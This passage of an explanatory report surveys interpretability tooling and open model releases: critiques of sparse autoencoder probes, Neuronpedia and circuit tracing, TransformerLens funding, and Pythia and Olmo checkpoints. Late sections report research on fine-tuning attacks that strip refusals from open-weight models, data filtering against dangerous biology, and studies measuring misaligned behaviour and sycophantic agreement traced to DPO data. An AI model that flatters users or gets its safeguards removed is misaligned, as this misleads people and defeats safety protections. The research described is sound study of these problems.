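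The group imagined a researcher who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and asked whether that researcher's test results improve when SAE probes are among the options. They did this because comparing the best of many SAEs with one ordinary probe would have favoured the SAEs, some of which would win by luck. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average. The group had expected SAEs to help when data are poor, so they also tried as few as two training examples, very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, and wrong labels on up to half of the training data. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average results in any of these conditions.

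SAE probes also tended to generalise worse to test texts that differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations because it never activated on the French phrase. This may be because Gemma Scope was trained mostly on English text.

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues had no access to that dataset, so they looked for a likely cause instead of repeating the test. The Anthropic method took each latent's highest coefficient anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted this method, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also draw on the whole text, so much of the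 apparent advantage had come from reading more of the text.

### Good scores for random models

Other groups asked whether the usual quality measures separate good dictionaries from bad ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers, which erased everything the models had learned.

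A language model then labeled 100 latents per SAE. To score each label, the group highlighted words in a text and asked the language model whether they were the ones that activate the latent. In many settings, labels for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that fed each word into the model as a new set of random numbers every time it appeared.

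The control suggests an explanation. Even in a random network, the word "cat" always starts out as the same list of numbers, so it leaves a recognisable trace in the activations. An SAE can learn a latent for that trace, and the label "the word cat" will then predict the latent's activity very well. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few words, while those from trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. This is a problem with the score more than with the dictionaries, because a latent can score highly without reflecting anything the model learned.

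Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made the SAE partly random. They trained their own SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In some they froze the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, and in others they let each decoder direction move only a limited distance. The partly random SAEs scored close to normal ones on how well labels fit (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing a model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

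The version with limited movement can still learn a good deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start r. If u is a useful direction at right angles to r, and both have length 1, training can reach 0.8r + 0.6u, which meets the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with u. High scores from this kind of SAE therefore do not prove that the measures are uninformative.

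Korznikov and colleagues avoided this difficulty in a second experiment by generating artificial activations, for which the right answer is known. Each activation was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, some common and most rare. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three, including the JumpReLU type used in Gemma Scope, recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. If real dictionaries behave the same way, they will tend to miss rare concepts even when they rebuild activations well.

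### Different runs, different latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that the features an SAE learns depend on its random seed, a number picked before training that determines the SAE's starting values and the order of the data. The seed should hardly matter if a dictionary is a catalogue of the model's concepts.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the differences on Pythia-160M, using TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents, of which 40 are active at a time. They paired each latent in one run with its closest counterpart in another. The paired directions were fairly similar, with an average cosine of 0.81. But the two SAEs often used different latents for the same text. The number active in both runs, divided by the number active in either, averaged 0.398.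 If n of the 40 match, then

n / (80 − n) = 0.398, so n ≈ 23

and the remaining 17 or so differ.

They tried allowing negative coefficients, penalising directions that overlap too much when used together, and giving the encoder several steps to find the best combination. On artificial data with independent random directions, the three changes together raised the overlap from 0.113 to 0.997. On Pythia they lowered it slightly, to 0.375, although the SAE rebuilt activations more accurately. Allowing negative coefficients alone worked best there, raising the overlap to 0.631 (about 31 latents in 40), but made reconstruction slightly worse.

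This matters less for classifying texts, where two different sets of latents can both be good enough, than for explaining how a model works. Nelson and colleagues point out that if two dictionaries imply different accounts of how a model works, those accounts cannot both be right. A researcher who bases an account on a downloaded dictionary is relying on the seed its makers happened to use.

### Better designs and the case for discovery

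SAE designers have responded with many new versions, which can be compared on a common benchmark, *SAEBench*, published by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in 2025. It has eight measures, including practical ones such as removing knowledge from a model, and comes with more than 200 SAEs of seven types. They found that improvements on the usual indirect measures did not reliably improve practical performance. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their own tasks on eight types of SAE that Karvonen's group had trained for Gemma 2 2B. Newer types did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

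Another reply is that critics have tested dictionaries on the wrong task. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are suited to discovering unknown concepts and are a poor choice for acting on known ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with an ordinary probe when the target is known, and considering an SAE when a reusable set of fine-grained features would help with exploration or with many different questions.

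Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in two datasets while studying SAE latents. A latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and three language models, by majority vote, later contradicted 25% of those labels. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, a punctuation latent separated the two quite well because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. The group then showed that an ordinary classifier could have revealed both problems. This weakens the case for SAEs, but the group found the problems through the latents first, and a researcher who didn't suspect a flaw might never have inspected the classifier closely enough to see it.

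The argument remains open partly because discovery is harder to score than steering. The results on random models and seeds raise more doubt about discovery than AxBench does. People exploring a dictionary rely on its labels to know what they have found, but a label can fit well even when the model has learned nothing. A concept may also appear in one run and not another. A surprising latent is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to check by other means.

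### Which tests needed a lab's dictionaries

| Test | Language models | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma Scope |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, Karvonen's SAEs |
| Heap and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | Their own |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B | Their own |
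| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Their own |

The tests of practical usefulness relied on published suites of SAEs, mainly Google DeepMind's. Without them, the Stanford group would have had to train large SAEs before it could criticise any, and readers could have blamed poor results on poor training. AxBench covers models only up to 9 billion parameters because Gemma Scope's SAEs for the 27-billion-parameter model had no public list of labels. The group also published its own dictionaries, with directions from difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 for 16,000 concepts.

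Researchers have to train new SAEs to study how training affects them, because a released SAE doesn't show what another random seed would have produced. Academic groups had enough compute to do this on a small scale. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of text, which took about 12 hours on one A100.

Reuse also spreads mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a Gemma Scope latent that identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Searching the labels for Italy would have missed it, and someone studying scientific authors might have picked it by mistake. AxBench drew its concepts from the same source. When dozens of studies use one dictionary and one set of labels, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they may share the same error.

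Labels are easier to fix, as Jørgensen and Hansen showed with one machine. Outsiders will find it harder to measure how much Gemma Scope depends on its random seeds. At the speed Korznikov and colleagues report, training an SAE on 4 billion tokens, the low end for Gemma Scope, would take about four days on one A100, so a university could compare several runs at a single site in the model. But only Google has the text needed to truly replicate a Gemma Scope dictionary.

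## Neuronpedia and Circuit Tracer: a small independent group hosts the field's viewer

The labels AxBench used came from Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse Gemma Scope and dozens of other releases without downloading them. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in 2023 and runs it with a small group called Decode Research. Companies had built viewers and similar tools before, but some of those tools did not last.

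### Microscope, Lucid and TransformerLens

In 2020 OpenAI opened Microscope, a website with pictures of what each significant neuron in several well-known vision models responds to. (A neuron is a single number in a network's activations.) If a researcher claimed that one neuron detected cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, readers could follow links to all three and judge the claim. The models and software were already public, but making the pictures for a whole network could take hundreds of GPU hours, according to OpenAI's *Microscope*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* quotes the company as saying that the main value lay in "persistent, shared artifacts".

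The software has not lasted well. Microscope's pictures came from Lucid, a library that Google released in 2018 with Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and that OpenAI helped maintain. According to Lucid's README, volunteers maintain the library, and it does not support version 2 of TensorFlow, the Google software it runs on. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, dates the last change to February 2023 and lists the repository as archived, with 85 issues still open. More than 4,600 people had starred it on GitHub, so lack of interest does not explain its decline.

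Anthropic built a tool called Garcon, which lets its staff look inside large language models. In *Garcon*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called it one of the core pieces of the company's interpretability infrastructure. Anthropic's research page, Transformer Circuits Thread, links to code for another tool, PySvelte, but offers only a written description of Garcon.

Neel Nanda, one of the people who wrote that description, later left Anthropic to do independent research. Plenty of free software existed for training and running models but very little for examining them, and Nanda was "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", according to the TransformerLens documentation. Nanda wrote TransformerLens to fill the gap and credits Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, as a heavy influence on its core features. The public therefore got a similar tool because an employee left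 Anthropic, rather than through a company release.

TransformerLens works through hooks, which are functions that the library calls at chosen points while the model runs. A hook can save the activation at that point or change it before the next layer receives it. A researcher might save an activation from a sentence about Dallas, insert it while the model processes a sentence about Oakland, and see whether the answer changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, still describes TransformerLens as a key practical tool for such experiments.

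### Opening a latent

Neuronpedia runs in a browser and, unlike TransformerLens, requires no programming. For example, its page for latent 5943 in layer 21 of the Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 2 2B shows the passages where the latent's coefficient was highest, with the relevant words highlighted. Neuronpedia found these passages by running the model on a large collection of texts in advance. The page also lists the next words that the latent makes more likely, in this case names of cities, and shows how often the latent is active.

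Above all this evidence is an automatic explanation, written by a language model that has seen some of it. Neuronpedia's usual method, *oai_token-act-pair*, is modified from one by OpenAI. It relies on the words that activate the latent, and it labelled latent 5943 as a mixture of locations, political words and code. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced a method that also gives the language model the list of words the latent promotes, and the new label was "cities". For another latent, the old method produced "citation numbers" even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the label. The new method also uses the word right after each activation, which was always the number 8, and it produced the label "say 8".

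Lin warns that the new method may miss subtle patterns that span longer passages. Decode ran it only on layers 16 to 25 of those transcoders, so it did not change the SAE labels AxBench had used.

The live test matters most because labels can be wrong. The visitor types a new sentence, Neuronpedia runs the model on it, and the page shows whether the latent becomes active. If a latent labeled "cities" stays inactive on Lyon and Osaka, it needs a different label. The visitor can also steer the model with the latent and see how its reply changes. On a separate search page, visitors can enter a topic to find latents with similar labels, or enter a piece of text to find the latents most active on it. Other programs can make the same requests through an API.

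### From a game to a public archive

Neuronpedia began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny OpenAI model, and used OpenAI's data and code. Lin turned it into a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons and a language model scored them. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game helped with only one narrow research question. In early 2024, on the advice of the researcher Joseph Bloom, Lin shut it down and started building services for interpretability researchers.

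Lin published the code on 31 March 2025, after putting most new features on hold for two months to clean it up. The release also included more than four terabytes of data covering 11 models, with over 60 million latents and concepts and over 50 million explanations. By late November 2026, Neuronpedia's front page listed 43 models and more than five terabytes of data. The page also advertised a search over 50 million latents, fewer than the total Lin gave in 2025. That figure is probably out of date or covers only part of the collection, because Gemma Scope 2 alone added more than 64 million.

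### How Circuit Tracer draws a graph

A page about one latent doesn't show how the model uses it. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how latents influence one another and the model's next word. It summarised them in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, which focused on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model.

An open version called circuit-tracer followed two months later. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as participants in the company's fellows programme, mentored by two Anthropic researchers, and Decode Research built it into Neuronpedia. The first graphs on the site used Google's Gemma 2 2B and the transcoders from Gemma Scope. Each of these graphs therefore depended on a method from Anthropic, a model and transcoders from Google, and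 a website run by Decode Research, which belonged to neither company.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the method. The program runs the model on one prompt and uses a transcoder to split the output of each MLP block into latents. It then holds fixed the model's attention patterns and the rescaling between layers. With these fixed, the input to any later latent t is a plain sum:

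input to t = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + contributions from the prompt's words + errors + a constant

Here a₁ is the coefficient of an earlier latent, and w₁ is how much each unit of that coefficient adds to t. Each product is the weight of an arrow in the graph. If a "Texas" latent has a coefficient of 4, and each unit adds 0.5 to the input of a latent that promotes "Austin", the arrow between them has a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2.

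The errors are whatever the transcoders failed to rebuild. They appear as separate points in the graph, and if much of the influence starts from them, the graph may be missing an important part of the computation.

Older methods switched off one latent at a time and reran the model each time, which is slow when thousands are active. Because the sum is linear, circuit-tracer can find every arrow into a latent with one backward pass, the kind of calculation used to find slopes in training. It works back from the ten most likely next words, or from fewer if fewer account for 95% of the probability. The full graph is too dense to read, so the user chooses how much of the influence to keep, such as 80%, and the program removes the rest.

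### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Hanna and colleagues demonstrated this with a prompt from Anthropic's papers, "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Gemma 2 2B correctly continues with "Austin". It might have memorised a direct link between the two cities, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

They generated the graph and inspected it by hand, reading the texts that activated each latent. They grouped several latents related to Texas into one unit, which they call a supernode. They did the same for a prompt about Oakland and found a group for California.

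The graph only suggested that the Texas group mattered, so they tested it by intervening. While the model processed the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to ten times the values they had taken in the Oakland prompt, all within layers 16 to 21. The table gives the model's likeliest next words. (The published chart words the prompt slightly differently, as "The state containing Dallas has its capital in".)

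| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | Sacramento | 0.303 |
| not | 0.077 | San | 0.112 |
| the | 0.053 | Austin | 0.087 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not | 0.077 |
| Fort | 0.036 | the | 0.041 |

Visitors to Neuronpedia can run similar tests without code. In Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), suppressing the "capital" group made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the Texas group made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin calls such results "pretty strong evidence" for the proposed steps but not proof.

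That seems about right. Multiplying activations by −4 or 10 pushes a model well outside its normal range, and a strong enough push will change almost any answer. But random damage would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had inserted. The experiment doesn't rule out a direct link from Dallas to Austin that works alongside the longer route, and "Austin" kept almost 9% of the probability.

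Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that each graph covers only one prompt, that nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into a general account of a task, and that people still do much of the labelling by hand. The method also holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. A group at Fudan University has since added attention to the graphs. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate the new version for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. The Fudan group could extend Anthropic's method because both the method and the models were open.

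### What outsiders still cannot inspect

Neuronpedia hosts the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic published with its papers, so anyone can open them. But the graphs cover only cases that Anthropic chose. Because Claude's weights and dictionaries are private, outsiders can't enter a new prompt, steer the model to test a proposed circuit or look for prompts on which the circuit fails.

Outsiders can test the method by repeating the experiment on Gemma, but the results are much weaker evidence about Claude, which might use a different mechanism to answer the same question. Hanna and colleagues report that their library handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's first version of the Qwen3 4B tracer accepted at most 64 tokens, too few for a long conversation or the kind of task people now give AI agents.

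Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, which reached Neuronpedia in May 2026, describe a model's activations in ordinary words. One part writes the description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from it. Andy Xu, an outside contributor, then trained one for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The Neuronpedia team found it "surprisingly workable" for simple concepts but could not reproduce more complex results, such as a model planning a line of poetry.

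The Jacobian Lens followed in July. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argue that a model has an internal workspace where it can hold a concept without writing it down, and the lens lists the concepts held there. When a Qwen model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens's top entry was "spiders", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. A separate lens has to be fitted to each model. Within days, Neuronpedia was offering lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B, and asking volunteers for more. Its front page lists no Claude models, so the public cannot use Anthropic's newest tools there on Anthropic's own models.

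### Who made what is on the front page

In late November 2026, Neuronpedia's front page listed 37 releases. The table counts each release once, under the maker credited there. People named without an institution count as individuals, except that a set of transcoders by Hanna and Piotrowski is grouped with their other work as Anthropic fellows.

| Type of maker | Releases | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 7 | Anthropic 3, Google DeepMind 2, OpenAI 2 |
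| Anthropic's fellows | 3 | Hanna and Piotrowski 2, Lu and colleagues 1 |
| Other companies | 2 | Alibaba, Goodfire |
| Universities | 5 | Fudan 3, Stanford 1, MIT 1 |
| Independent organisations | 3 | Apollo Research, EleutherAI, Neuronpedia itself |
| Named individuals | 15 | David Chanin 5, others 10 |
| Anonymous, under peer review | 2 | |

The count is crude because it gives a single SAE the same weight as all of Gemma Scope 2 and doesn't show how many people use each release. The universities' share is probably too low because some of the individuals, such as Dunefsky, then at Yale, were students or academics. Chanin, who has five entries, develops SAELens, Decode's own library for training SAEs.

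Even so, individuals and independent organisations make up almost half of the list. But seven of the nine releases that Neuronpedia features at the top of the page come from Anthropic, its fellows or Google DeepMind.

Of the 43 models on the list, counting base and chat versions separately, Google made 21 and Alibaba 12. Meta and OpenAI made three each, and DeepSeek made one. Two nonprofits made the other three, the Allen Institute for AI two and EleutherAI one. No university made any. Many kinds of people can produce a dictionary or a new way to display one, but nearly all of them work on models that a company chose to release.

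### Who keeps the tools running

Until 2026, somebody had to rewrite each new type of model inside TransformerLens before researchers could study it there. The rewritten version could also give slightly different numbers from the original, as Dumas (2025) notes in *nnterp*. Larson (2026) admits in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support lagged behind the field while requests for particular models piled up. Version 3.0 leaves the original model code in place and connects to it through an adapter. It covers 48 model designs, up from about two dozen families in version 2.0, and took more than a year to build.

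The people who did this work were software engineers. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Bryce Meyer describes taking over as part-time maintainer of TransformerLens after a chat with Joseph Bloom. In 2025 Meyer sought money on Manifund, a website where donors pay for small projects. *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* requested $10,000 for two months of Meyer's time and $3,000 for an assistant. A full $30,000 would have kept Meyer on the project for the rest of the year. Based on the average that Klyman and colleagues give, an AI research scientist at a company like Meta earns more than that in five weeks.

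One supporter counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on the library, including some from Meta. Yet the initial money came from Nanda, who had created the library and declared this as a conflict of interest. Meyer later found funding for full-time work until the end of the year. When Meyer had to step back, Jonah Larson, a former colleague, took over in February 2026.

Professors do little of this work, which isn't surprising since universities mainly reward papers. A new tool can lead to a paper, as circuit-tracer and nnterp did, but fixing its bugs for years afterward doesn't, although users may need that more. Students who write research software also graduate, and the students who replace them need their own results. Callum McDougall, who used TransformerLens to build the ARENA course, called running such libraries smoothly "a neglected and difficult task". NNsight,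 which now powers several of Neuronpedia's models, is a partial exception because a university project with its own engineers maintains it.

AI has made some of the work cheaper. Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that building an interpretability tool often takes a few dollars and a good prompt, and Larson is developing a way to have Claude draft adapters for new models. People still have to check the results, and Lin had already apologised for a backlog of unreviewed outside contributions in June 2025, when coding agents were less productive than they are now.

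### One host, partly funded by a lab

Neuronpedia also has to pay for machines. Users generated almost 5,000 attribution graphs in the first two weeks or so, and by June 2025 other programs were sending the site up to 100,000 requests a day. Lin charges nothing, even for researchers who need a higher limit. Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic among its supporters but doesn't disclose how much each gives. Small donations probably contribute little, since the only donor shown on the fundraising page *Decode* is Chanin, who works on Decode's software.

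The most immediate risk is delay. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that at the end of January the handful of people at Neuronpedia were still preparing labels and pages for some of the models, to make Google's dictionaries easy to browse. If Neuronpedia closed, many links in published research would also stop working, including the circuit-tracer paper's links to its full graphs.

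Anthropic's funding raises a different concern, because Decode must decide which methods to support first and Anthropic also supplies many of the releases it features. There is no evidence that Anthropic has influenced those choices. Neuronpedia hosts dictionaries from Anthropic's competitors, as well as AxBench, whose results reflected poorly on SAEs in general. A simpler explanation for the featured list is that Anthropic produces a lot of interpretability research and spends time helping outsiders use it. In 2025 it worked with Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode on a joint review of circuit tracing, for which four teams shared the testing of eleven kinds of transcoder. Still, a small group may find it hard to turn down a funder's next project, and losing that funder could hurt the site even if the two never disagreed.

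Lin's decision to open the code and data would limit the damage if Neuronpedia shut down. Both carry the permissive MIT licence, so anyone can run a private copy of Neuronpedia, load their own dictionaries or start a rival. The exported data would fit on one ordinary hard drive, so a university library could keep a copy for almost nothing. The live tests, steering and new graphs would be harder to replace, because a successor would need GPUs and engineers as well as the files. Lucid's code was open too, and users had made more than 600 copies of it on GitHub by the time its repository was archived.

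## Pythia and Olmo: nonprofits publish training checkpoints and data

The dictionaries and graphs on Neuronpedia describe finished models. They may show that a model represents whether a statement is true, but finding out when in training it began to do so requires earlier copies of the same model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes such checkpoints from the whole of training for its OLMo-3 7B. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) used them to fit probes that pick out true statements from the model's activations, with a million labels at each checkpoint. The probe's error was 0.286 after 10,000 steps of the model's training, 0.151 at the end of the first training stage and 0.105 at the end of the second.

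Answering other questions also requires the training data. If a model flatters its users, a researcher may want to know which training texts led it to do so, and whether it would behave differently without them. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without those texts, which nobody outside the company can do if the company keeps them secret.

### What companies leave out

Researchers often get only a model's final weights, as Ai2 noted in November 2026 when it announced a week of new releases. Companies say little about their data even when discussing safety. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that several frontier developers mention removing harmful text before training, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, by what method or how it judged the result.

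Competition is probably one reason companies withhold their training data and recipes. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work and the rest into the final model. Publishing the data and recipe would give rivals the results of that exploration.

Companies that fear copyright lawsuits also have little reason to publish their training text, because authors could then check whether their books are in it. Outside researchers have already used Ai2's releases to study how models reuse human-written text.

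Companies can also cite the risk of misuse as a reason to withhold training data. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but, as a precaution, withheld the dataset of text they had filtered out, which dealt with dangerous biology. Their first filter passed more than 90% of documents without further review, so the risk of misuse doesn't explain why a company would withhold the rest of its data.

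### Pythia: the same text in the same order

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released Pythia in 2023 for people who wanted to study model training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained one model of each size on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and another on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. It trained all eight models in each set on the same text in the same order.

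In each training step, a Pythia model read 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens:

1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens per step

2,097,152 × 143,000 steps ≈ 300 billion tokens

EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model: one before training, one every 1,000 steps, and ten more within the first 512 steps, when a model changes fastest. Among the other suites Biderman and colleagues compared, GPT-Neo had the next most, with at least 30 per model, while Meta's OPT had two.

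The fixed order matters as much as the number of checkpoints. If a model fails at a task at step 64,000 and succeeds at step 65,000, a researcher can list the 1,024,000 passages it was trained on in between and look for the cause. With most other models, the researcher would not know what the training data was. To find out that Jurassic-1, a commercial model, had been trained on the Pile, Biderman and colleagues had to get it to reproduce pieces of the text, and they then confirmed this privately.

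Pythia's developers also tested whether the pronouns in training text affect a model's gender bias. They went back to earlier checkpoints and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most of the pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender bias on a targeted benchmark. Since the rest of the training stayed the same, the pronoun change is the obvious explanation.

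### A model that never read the biology

EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the most ambitious test so far outside the companies of removing data from a model's training set. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether an open-weight model could be safer because it had never learned something dangerous. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals that companies train into their models, and existing defences against this failed within several hundred training steps, often sooner.

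The group used the design of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model and trained its own models on 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM, a public collection of web text. To filter the data, it first used a language model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 papers on biology that could also help someone make a weapon. The filter flagged every document with at least two of these terms. In the strictest version, the group removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, it used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the final phase and kept about half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

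It was difficult to measure the models' ignorance with the standard test, WMDP-Bio. Each question has four answers, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the answers side by side. The filtered models scored at chance on that version. On subjects other than biology, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

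Then the group attacked its own models by training them on the biology papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. The filtered models resisted the attack for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is a small gain in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run a few thousand more. They expect good data to be harder to get than the extra training steps, because WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make.

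Filtering did not help when the attacker supplied the knowledge. When given the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

This experiment needed a public text collection and a published design that outsiders could train from scratch, but not Pythia's checkpoints. CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated GPUs for developing the filters, and the attacks ran on a British public computing cluster. Kyle O'Brien then took part in a related study with models of the same size, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which added synthetic documents about AI systems to the training text instead of removing documents. Adding more stories about well-behaved AI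 reduced a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. The effect shrank after later training but did not disappear.

### Olmo and its newer, smaller relative

Pythia's models were trained only to continue text. To study how a chatbot learns its conversational behavior, researchers also need checkpoints and data from the later stages of training, which Ai2 publishes with Olmo. Ai2 is a Seattle nonprofit that the late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014.

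Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* calls the release a "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint and dataset on the way to the final model. Ai2 trains the base model on general text, then on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then on pairs of better and worse replies (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and finally with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. It publishes the data for each stage. An update in December 2025, Olmo 3.1, extended the larger model's reinforcement learning by 21 days on 224 GPUs. Ai2 has also published WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

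OlmoTrace, a tool built on this openness, highlights phrases in a model's reply that appear word for word in its training data and shows the documents they come from. Ai2 notes that it works with any model, but only for someone who has the training data. According to The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data*, users can determine whether a reply comes from memory, creative combination or hallucination. This is more than matching text can establish, because a sentence may appear in many training documents without any one of them having mattered, and a document can shape a reply without sharing a phrase with it. To better identify causes, a team at Georgia Tech used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected a given answer. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how the team applied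 them to Olmo's ability to interpret people's beliefs and intentions.

On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, a direct successor to Pythia. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* explains that Pythia is outdated because its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, and can't process more than 2,048 tokens at once.

| | Pythia | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 2023 | 2026 |
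| Models | 16, in eight sizes | 5 |
| Parameters | 70 million to 12 billion | 275 million to 2.7 billion |
| Training tokens per model | 300 billion | 623 billion to 5.27 trillion |
| Checkpoints | 154 per model | 1,707 in total |
| Longest input | 2,048 tokens | About 64,000 tokens |

Training the smallest Olmicro model takes eight Nvidia B300 chips about a day, so a well-equipped university group could repeat it. The largest takes 128 of these chips about a week. A typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use four chips, which would take more than seven months to train the largest model even if they were as fast as B300s.

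All Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so a difference between a small one and a large one is probably due to size. Olmicro lacks this control because its larger models were trained on much more text than its smaller ones, and researchers can't easily separate the effect of size from the effect of more training text. Also, 80% of Olmicro's layers use recurrence instead of attention, so methods that assume attention in every layer will need changes.

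### Where a habit comes from

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used the later checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B to measure sycophantic agreement, the tendency to go along with whatever the user believes, after each stage. The rate more than doubled with DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning.

Because the DPO data is public, the study could test its two largest parts separately. Each has 125,000 pairs of replies, and another 10,000 pairs come from longer conversations. In the first part, the better reply always comes from Qwen3-32B and the worse one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. In the second, a GPT model judged which reply was better. The study trained one model on each part, starting both from the SFT checkpoint. The model trained on the Qwen pairs became more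 sycophantic than the one trained on GPT's judgements.

The formula for DPO suggests how this could happen even when the pairs have nothing to do with flattery. For each reply, let the gain be the logarithm of its probability under the current model, minus the logarithm of its probability under the model as it was before DPO. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log s(β × (gain of better reply − gain of worse reply))

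where s squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift. At the start both gains are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the difference in gains is log 4 = 1.386. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. Only the difference between the two replies counts, so the model can learn anything that consistently sets them apart. If the large Qwen model agrees with people more readily than the small one, Olmo may pick that up along with the better writing.

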